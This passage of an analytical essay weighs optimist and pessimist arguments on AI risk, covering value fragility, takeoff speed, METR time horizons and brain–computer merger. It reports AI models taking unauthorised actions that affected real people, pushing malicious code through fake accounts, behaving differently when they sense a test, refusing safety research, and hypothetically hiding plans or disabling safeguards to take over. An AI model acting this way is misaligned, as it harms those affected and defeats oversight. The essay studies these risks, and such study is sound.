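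The usual reply to Barnett, that knowing human values is different from acting on them, is correct but can be overstated. Current models act on their users' wishes most of the time, and one commenter asked how anyone could tell that a model merely predicts human preferences without having any. Vojta Kovarik, who later co-wrote the paper on extinction, accepted in the same discussion that language models care about people's preferences. He thought the hard part was getting powerful AIs to care robustly, including under much greater optimisation pressure. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models that users could not trick into breaking their rules.

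### Aiming for obedience instead

An optimist can also accept fragility and deny that it matters much. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith grants that a long-term goal has to be almost exactly right if an AI optimises it extremely hard, and that present methods probably won't get it that close. But he thinks developers should be building an AI that follows instructions safely, rather than one they would trust to run the universe, and he argues that this task leaves much more room for error.

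The motives that matter most for this purpose are about the AI's own actions, such as an unwillingness to deceive people or resist being shut down. They can be strange by human standards as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would but are still reliable enough to use. In the railway example, a firm refusal to turn both trains would prevent the crash even if the agent continued to value the crash.

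An AI with bad goals may look for harmful options that its scruples don't cover. Kovarik and colleagues note that a powerful agent might get round external restrictions by acting through people, building other machines, disabling the safeguards or doing something nobody had foreseen. In an essay written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith recognises the problem of loopholes and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down chances to seize power. He hopes that less capable systems will be safe enough to help researchers find a better approach.

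A pessimist who accepts his argument no longer has to ask whether an AI's values are perfect, but must still ask whether its scruples will hold as it becomes more capable.

### What tests of current models show

Developers and outside evaluators now test models directly for bad behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with the research. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise.

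Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions. METR had also cited limited capabilities in 2025, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low.

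Limited capability is a good reason to feel safe with a particular model, but it doesn't show that the model has the intended values. At an optimising power of 1, the railway agent is almost harmless, and its record would look much like that of an agent with no preferences. At a power of 50, the agent causes a crash 99% of the time with the same values. The August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

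Test results are harder to interpret when the model recognises the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

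XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the follow-up to the cybersecurity incident, but that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why. Better training would explain the improvement, but so would the models getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

If a model could not tell when it was being tested and passed 1,000 independent tests, evaluators could be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 0.3% of similar ones. That would be useful support for Carlsmith's approach, which needs good behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet. It would be much weaker evidence against fragility, because a powerful optimiser may steer towards the rare situations where its values are wrong.

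Failures are easier to interpret, since even one shows that an AI model does not reliably behave as its developers intended. But a failure doesn't show how much of the future's value the same flaw would destroy in a superintelligence. Kovarik and colleagues note that the direct experiment would be too dangerous to run if there is any real chance the hypothesis is true. They also doubt that mathematics can easily replace the experiment, because a mathematical model realistic enough to be informative may be too complicated to solve.

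## Will progress be gradual enough to correct mistakes?

Nobody can safely build a flawed superintelligence as a test, but developers may be able to learn from the failures of weaker systems first. How much they can learn depends partly on whether takeoff is hard (taking days to months) or gradual (taking years or longer).

Optimists find gradual progress reassuring because early failures would be small enough to study and fix. Each generation of AI could also help people check the next one and defend against its misuse. Governments, employers and schools would have time to adjust, which matters most to Altman's version of the argument.

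People often use the word "continuity" to cover three separate questions: whether AI ever becomes much more capable in a single step, how fast progress is if it doesn't, and whether safety methods that work on weaker systems still work on stronger ones. Progress without any jumps could still be too fast for people to correct their mistakes. Slow progress would not help much if the methods stopped working just when a failure became fatal.

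### Can one system pull far ahead?

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. MIRI later collected their blog posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands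 of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AI minds to manage without such a community.

He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's computer mouse did little to help him think, whereas an AI that is better at AI research can immediately be used to improve AI.

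The leading AI companies have stayed fairly close together so far, as Hanson's account of leaks would predict. But companies can try to stop the leaks. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI does more of the research inside one company, fewer of the small insights may reach the others.

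Mistakes are easier to survive when there are several competitors, since one company's AI could help contain another's. This works less well if the AIs all have the same flaw, which is possible when companies train them on similar data with similar methods.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% a year, close to its recent growth rate, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest economic change in history.

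One argument for a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. Companies would rush to use and improve it. On this view, a slow takeoff transforms the world earlier than a fast one, because AI has huge effects well before it reaches superintelligence.

The usual counterexample to gradual progress is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have fairly similar brains, yet only humans went to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build technology, so it could leave easy improvements untouched for a long time. Engineers who want those abilities will look for the improvements and find them sooner. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps in AI than in evolution, though engineers also overlook easy improvements.

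Yudkowsky took a different view in conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher at OpenAI, in September 2021. Ngo thought AI might surpass people at science before it became good at pursuing large goals in the world, and so could help with alignment while still fairly safe. Yudkowsky thought these abilities were hard to separate, because an AI that can find plans for solving very hard scientific problems can also find plans for outwitting people.

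He did not insist on a jump at any particular point. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with access to its own code, could improve itself to strong superintelligence, but he was less sure about AI below that level. He also treated rapid gains from larger training runs as a separate possibility, and acknowledged that deep learning had generalised faster and earlier than he had suggested in his arguments with Hanson.

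Smooth progress up to the threshold therefore fits Yudkowsky's view almost as well as Christiano's. Their views differ mainly on what happens near that threshold, where there is no evidence yet.

### DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a more limited claim than Christiano's. It relies on "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually. Shah and colleagues write that if AI jumped from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very probably have missed some major problem. They add that progress does not appear to be this discontinuous.

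If the assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation and find the flaws that appear as capabilities grow. They also don't need methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI, because they only have to prepare for the next few increases in scale at a time.

But the assumption doesn't limit how fast AI can progress in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave very little time to notice and react to problems. In response, they say AI may have to take over more of the safety work. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence for future research. An optimist can fairly cite them against sudden jumps, but not as assurance that people will have time to adapt or that today's methods will work on a superintelligence.

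Some direct evidence supports continuity. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted that companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without producing any very large jumps.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. This looked like a sudden jump in ability rather than gradual progress. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

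*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, collected the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equally good, partly because they looked at results from an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

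Those benchmarks mostly measure the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so more searching could explain much of the increase. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI scanners.

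So one skill did jump, by about seven months' worth of ordinary progress. This counts against the view that AI never departs from its trends, but it falls far short of a hard takeoff, which would need a much larger jump across nearly every skill at once.

Whether Claude Mythos breaks DeepMind's assumption of gradual progress depends on how quickly the inputs grew. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the model was no break in the trend once he allowed for its larger size and the time that had passed, but added that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break in itself. Shah and colleagues assume gradual progress only when inputs increase gradually, so a company that suddenly finds a way to use far more computing power could produce a jump without contradicting them.

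A model can also become more capable after it has passed its safety tests. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites research by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that giving a model more computing power when it is used can greatly improve its ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. A safety test run with one amount of computing power may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model can do with ten times as much.

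Jumps are hard to measure at all because, as Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, no scale of AI capability has equal units in the way a thermometer does. A ten-point gain on a benchmark may be a small improvement in one part of its range and an enormous one in another. Epoch AI's estimate in months is easier to interpret, but it still assumes that the index would have kept rising in a straight line. How long competitors take to match the model will be a better check, because it doesn't depend on the scale.

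Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was undecided about how large an advance Mythos was but argued that a straight trend line does not rule out huge jumps in practical impact. An AI that can complete only nineteen of the twenty steps in a cyberattack may do no damage, but gaining the ability to complete the last one can let it take over a network.

Project Glasswing is encouraging for optimists, since defenders got the model before most attackers. They had this head start because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. Seven months is also long enough to matter to anyone who planned their defences around the trend.

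### Smooth growth at METR's pace

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.

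A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster. An AI with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every such task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

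METR (2026) found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, but the doubling time has been falling. Greenblatt put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure, about 110 days (3.6 months). Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, growth over any period is:

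growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

At 3.33 doublings a year, the horizon would grow about 10-fold in one year and about 100-fold in two. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven working weeks. After two years it would be about 2,700 hours, or around sixteen months of full-time work.

The horizon rises gradually, by about 0.6% a day, but institutions respond much more slowly. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 39 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021.

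| Response | Time taken | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains a model (hypothetical) | 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Regulator issues an emergency rule (hypothetical) | 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| International standard | 36 months | 35 times | 1,024 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 48 times | About 1,800 times |

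A developer can still correct a mistake before its models have changed very much. But by the time a legislature finishes writing rules for today's AI, AI will be quite different, and the rules won't fit it unless they are general enough to cover systems that nobody has seen yet. Altman's argument depends on society as a whole learning from its mistakes, and at this pace much of society would be too slow.

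The calculation depends on the trend continuing, and on the time horizon measuring something that matters. The trend is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 3.6-month doubling time, an error of that size would put a year's growth between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But at the present pace, that would change when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

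However, equal percentage increases in time horizon do not always reflect equal improvements in AI. The statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length rises from two minutes to thirty. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth exaggerates how much AI improved, though today's horizons are far above this range.

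The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that AI does worse on messier work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times the one in Google's.

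A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same curve as the benchmarks, it would be only about eighteen months behind, which is little time for a legislature to act. But Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the gap will widen and people will have much longer to respond. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it will, but optimists like Altman should watch this evidence most closely.

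The pace could also increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed as a reason to expect that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. Mowshowitz responded to the same estimate with "We are running out of time." His fear doesn't depend on a sudden jump, because safety work could fall behind even if progress stays smooth.

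### Only one attempt

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground, but they can't repair it once it is out of reach. AI developers can similarly test their methods on systems too weak to take over the world, but the methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do it. If that system does take over, people won't be able to apply what they learned from the failure.

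This argument applies to gradual progress too. Suppose each new model is 1% more capable than the last. Eventually one model will be able to succeed at a takeover where its predecessor would have failed. The two models are almost identical, so an optimist can reasonably expect safety methods that worked on the earlier one to work on the later one. The pessimist answers that the earlier model may have behaved well only because it expected to lose. Making the steps between models smaller doesn't resolve this disagreement about why the earlier model behaved well.

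In 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might at first plot openly because it had not yet realised that it should hide its plans from the people running it. He gave better than even odds that this stage would occur. Later, the AI would understand how people react to what they see and would stop plotting openly. Its developers might mistakenly conclude that their latest training had worked. Because real success would look much the same from outside, optimists need a way to examine a model's goals that does not rely only on its behaviour.

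How much gradual progress helps depends on whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones. Suppose developers build twenty models in succession, each with a 5% chance of acquiring dangerous goals, and only the last five are strong enough to take over. Without learning, the chance that at least one of those five has dangerous goals is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If developers learn from failures among the first fifteen and reduce the chance to 1% for each of the last five, the chance of at least one dangerous model among them falls to about 5%. If the lessons apply only to weak models, it stays at 23%, even if the twenty models are built over fifty years.

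Goertzel's optimism depends heavily on this kind of carry-over, because he expects a fast takeoff once AGI reaches human level. People would have to instil compassion in the AI before then, and that compassion would have to last through changes that nobody had time to supervise. Altman's gradual takeoff would give people more chances to intervene, but they would still have to recognise which failures matter.

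The pessimist argument is weaker if no single system ever has a decisive chance. In Hanson's world of many competitors, an AI that wanted to take over would have to defeat other AIs as well as people. It might try too early and fail, which would give everyone a warning. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would make good use of such a warning. He pointed out in 2021 that Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans but changed American institutions very little. His judgment is too harsh, since the first vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery, much faster than any earlier vaccine. But if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold during a response that takes a year.

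## Would merging with machines keep humans safe?

People who are too slow to correct a superintelligence from outside might still be safe if they became part of it. Merger means joining human minds to AI. It could happen through brain–computer interfaces (devices that read or stimulate brain activity), through other kinds of enhancement, or through uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of someone's mind. The argument that merger will keep humans safe depends on four claims:

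1. People can merge with machines.
2. The merger will arrive before superintelligence, or together with it.
3. Merged humans will keep real control over what the combined system does.
4. Their values will survive the change.

Many pessimists accept the first claim, which appears on the list of shared beliefs in the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel. A pessimist can accept it and still expect catastrophe, because the merger might come too late or leave the machine in charge. The two camps disagree about the other three claims.

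### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

Kurzweil makes the boldest version of the argument. He thinks there will be no separate AI for people to fight, because AI will become part of them. He now advises Subsense, a company working towards this. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes its plan. People would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. At the September event announcing his role, Kurzweil said that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". The company showed a non-working mock-up of the cap, and its experiments on living animals have so far involved mice.

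Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He worries that people can communicate with computers only as fast as they can speak or type, which Scientific American reports he calls the "bandwidth problem". Neuralink's long-term aim is to speed up this communication until humans and AI live in symbiosis. The hope is that people with a fast enough connection could take part in what AI does instead of waiting for the results. In a 2024 podcast interview (Fridman, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years.

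In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) He counted many things as a merger, from electrodes in the brain to a really close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that befriending a chatbot is not truly merging with it. The objection is fair, because friends can still want incompatible things, which is the problem Altman wanted a merger to solve.

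His argument about two species also has a gap. An AI that already had the goal of dominating would agree to a merger only if the merger served its own aims, and if it had no such goal, there would be no conflict to prevent. The argument therefore works best if people merge with AI before any AI becomes powerful enough to refuse, and it requires that no powerful AI stays separate. Giving brain implants to some of an AI company's customers, for example, would not change the systems running independently in its data centres.

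Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, in a personal capacity according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI and other investors put $252 million into the company, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Merge Labs wants to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, and to make the signal clearer by adding proteins to the neurons. This could reach far more of the brain than electrodes do, with less surgery.

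In May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his 2017 essay. The two positions are closer than the contrast suggests, since he proposed the merger as a way to avoid being replaced. But people may not be able to stop using a machine that does part of their thinking as they could stop using a tool.

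### How much a person can communicate

Musk's version assumes that people form thoughts much faster than they can say or write them. Zheng and Meister (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimate that the senses take in at least a billion bits per second, while human behaviour puts out only about 10. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

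The estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. When someone types, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so if an average word has five characters:

bits per second ≈ words per minute × 5 ÷ 60

A fast typist who manages 120 words a minute therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

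Other methods give higher figures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech, which holds across 17 languages because faster languages carry less information per syllable. According to the same survey, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski think the limit of 10 bits per second applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle reads the evidence as showing a limit below 50, even though he works for a company that makes implants. These figures differ from each other far less than they differ from Musk's figure of a million.

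More electrodes would not necessarily close that gap. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the signals a device can record from what a person means to express. A speech implant may pick up words a person is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. The person still has to choose among them and confirm the choice, and extra electrodes do little to speed that up. Zheng and Meister suggest, half-jokingly, that typing through an implant with a huge number of channels might be about as fast as making a phone call.

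All these measurements come from people acting through their bodies, as Jiang acknowledges. People might form plans or meanings faster than their hands and mouths can express them. Musk may turn out to be right, but nobody has measured the faster thinking his argument relies on.

### What implants can do now

The progress for paralysed people is impressive. Neuralink reported in October 2026 that a participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, according to SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026). Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10. The mouse figure depends on the test, since *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found about 5 to 6. Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, reached less than half a bit per second.

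Later in October, Neuralink published early results for a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. In the first week after surgery, the implant turned attempted speech into 75 words a minute, with 5.8% of them wrong. Huxiu's *Neuralink公布VOICE项目早期数据* (2026) cautions that there is no full paper yet, and that the company has not explained whether 75 was the average or the peak. The same article describes a patient of a University of California, Davis team who has used a speech implant at home for 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences, which is better evidence that people can rely on such a device day to day.

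| What someone measured or estimated | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Everything the human senses take in | About 1,000,000,000 |
| Speech, estimated from syllables | 39 |
| Neuralink cursor control, October 2026 | 11.3 |
| Deliberate human behaviour | About 10 |
| Ordinary mouse | 5 to 10 |
| Neuralink speech at 75 words a minute, by the formula above | About 6 |
| Brainfingers headband | 0.3 to 0.5 |

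The implant maker Paradromics advertises that its device can carry more than 200 bits of information per second, which may be far more than its user can deliberately express.

Implants now let some paralysed people work a computer about as quickly as other people do by hand, but they do not yet give a healthy person any clear advantage over a mouse and a microphone. Bostrom expected this in *Superintelligence*. He argues, in a passage reproduced in *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, that healthy people can get most of the benefits of implants from computers outside their bodies, with much less risk and expense. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so "we do not need to plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet. Bostrom was writing about whether implants could make people superintelligent, which he thought unlikely. His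 argument is weaker against implants that restore lost abilities, or against a future device that could change how people think as well as how fast they communicate.

Jiang is also sceptical about downloading skills into the brain. Playing the piano depends on the player's hand shape, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so one pianist's brain activity would not fit another person's body. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but that is very different from downloading a skill. Jiang leaves open whether a device could deliver purely factual knowledge.

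### Would the merger arrive in time?

Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's essay, recounts that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant on 28 January 2024. Exactly two years later the company had 21 participants, according to a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. That means the number doubled about every five and a half months. If that rate continued, Neuralink would reach a billion people in 2037. This is a very generous extrapolation, because growth from a single patient always looks fast and each participant needs brain surgery. Even so, Hassabis expects AGI years earlier, by the end of 2029.

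Performance has improved more slowly. In a 2017 study, the fastest participant reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's latest record, nine years later, is about three times as fast. To reach a million bits per second by August 2029, as Musk thought possible, the record would have to double every two months. METR's time horizon for AI is currently growing tenfold a year.

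Today's devices also record from very little of the brain. According to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), 1,000 electrodes can capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph has an interest in making this point because it is developing an ultrasound device to replace electrodes, but Merge Labs chose ultrasound for much the same reason. Alex Blania, another Merge Labs founder, told Core Memory that the work would "probably take many years". Altman thinks the singularity is about to begin, which seems to be well before Merge Labs would finish that work.

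Optimists can reply that AI will speed up work on interfaces. OpenAI expects AI to accelerate Merge Labs' research in bioengineering and neuroscience, and this seems likely. But then better AI would come before the merger. Goertzel described that order in his 2010 essay on the IEET site, where he imagined people creating advanced AGI and then linking their brains with it. Such a merger might be wonderful, but it could not have made the first AGI safe.

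A gradual takeoff could give people time to merge, because for several years AI might be good enough to design brain interfaces but too weak to take over. Researchers would still have to test the devices in living brains and wait to see whether the effects lasted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects slow experiments of this kind to hold some fields back.

### Control inside a merged mind

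If the interface does arrive in time, a limit of 10 bits per second would not by itself deprive people of control, because a few choices can direct a lot of activity. Jiang gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube, who makes only a few decisions each second while their practised hands carry out every grip and turn. A merged person might direct an AI in the same way.

But hands have no goals of their own, whereas a superintelligent component might, and it would make most of the decisions. If it made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a second and the person could check ten, 99% would go unchecked. The person would have to trust the machine to fill in the details as they would have wanted, which requires someone to have already solved alignment. Musk's kind of merger would let people give the AI more instructions without giving it the goal of following them.

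Competition could also push the human part aside. The person's own thinking would be a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, limiting the merged team's speed however fast the machine became. A rival without a person would not have this limit. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. But today the best chess programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. People may stay useful for longer in running a country or a company, which involves deciding which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to reach them. They would keep that role only if the machine or the law still left those decisions to them.

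Altman's own essay gives some reason for concern. He wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, citing as evidence that "our phones control us" and that social media feeds determine how people feel. He admitted finding the algorithms very hard to resist. If these are the early stages of a merger, people have been losing control as the connection has grown closer.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to imagine how people will keep any grasp on the world without some fusion of humans and machines. A pessimist could accept this, because the argument explains why people might need a merger to work but gives no reason to think that it will.

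### Whose values survive?

Kurzweil could answer that critics who worry about control misunderstand him, because the artificial part would be as much a part of the person as the left half of the brain, and no one would have to supervise it as a separate party. This answer holds only if the person's values would spread to the new part.

If developers train the artificial part the way they train AI models today, the person could have an alignment problem inside their own head. The small errors that worry Yudkowsky would matter just as much there, since Kurzweil expects the artificial part to do most of the thinking. A company could also own that part and be able to change it with a software update.

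Uploading avoids some of this, because an exact copy of a brain would start with the original's values. The danger would come later, when the copy began to improve itself and had to decide which changes to accept. Ordinary people's values also change, through education, illness and old age, and Goertzel expects human values to keep evolving alongside AGI. Whether the result would still count as human survival depends partly on what makes a future good.

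A merger could also preserve the values of only a few people. Core Memory reports that making enough gene therapy to spread Merge Labs' proteins through an adult brain would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not far more. At $300,000 each, treating eight billion people would cost about twenty times the world's annual output. The price would surely fall, just as the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from around $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 today. But that took about two decades, and the first people to gain a large advantage in intelligence might use it to keep others from catching up. Altman wanted a team whose members all care about one another's wellbeing, but people on the same team don't always care about each other.

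Some people will also refuse to merge. Goertzel would like to become a "transhuman superbeing", but he doesn't want anyone to be forced, and he hopes ordinary humans will continue if they wish to. Merging could not protect the people who refuse. They would depend on the goodwill of beings far more powerful than they are, which is the position pessimists fear for everyone.

### Making people smarter first

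Pessimists also see a use for human enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky has long favoured using such a halt to make some people much more intelligent, for instance by changing their genes, so that they can solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.

This plan also depends on human values surviving enhancement, but it relies on a weaker version of that claim than Kurzweil does. A person with better genes for intelligence would still have a human brain, grow up among other people, and feel boredom and pain like anyone else. Changes of this size would preserve more of what people value than handing most of their thinking to a new machine would. They would also happen slowly enough for others to notice if something went wrong. Some risk remains, since a brilliant person can be cruel or reckless, and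 a small group of such people could itself become dangerous.

The plan depends on the halt, because without one, smarter people might build superintelligence sooner. AISafety's *What are brain-computer interfaces?* raises the possibility that brain interfaces could hasten an intelligence explosion by helping researchers solve the hard problems of AI more quickly. If optimists get better interfaces while AI development continues, they could therefore have less time to merge.

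The halt would also have to last a long time. If doctors could safely enhance embryos in 2030, the first of those children would be 25 in 2056. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody yet knows how to raise an adult's intelligence by a large amount. Goertzel thinks humanity will never voluntarily halt technical progress, and Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped". If they are right, Yudkowsky's plan won't have enough time to work, even if his reasons for it are good. Someone who shares his fears about alignment but agrees with Goertzel and Altman about the halt might then support work on brain interfaces, even if they thought it had only a small chance of keeping humans safe.

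## What counts as a good outcome, and what delay costs

Yudkowsky wants a halt to be temporary. He and Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, that humanity should build superintelligence "someday", once people understand it much better. They hope that humans or their descendants will live alongside strange new kinds of mind, and they call a future frozen in twenty-first-century values "outright dystopian". *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* also reports Yudkowsky saying that only superintelligence can get humanity to other galaxies.

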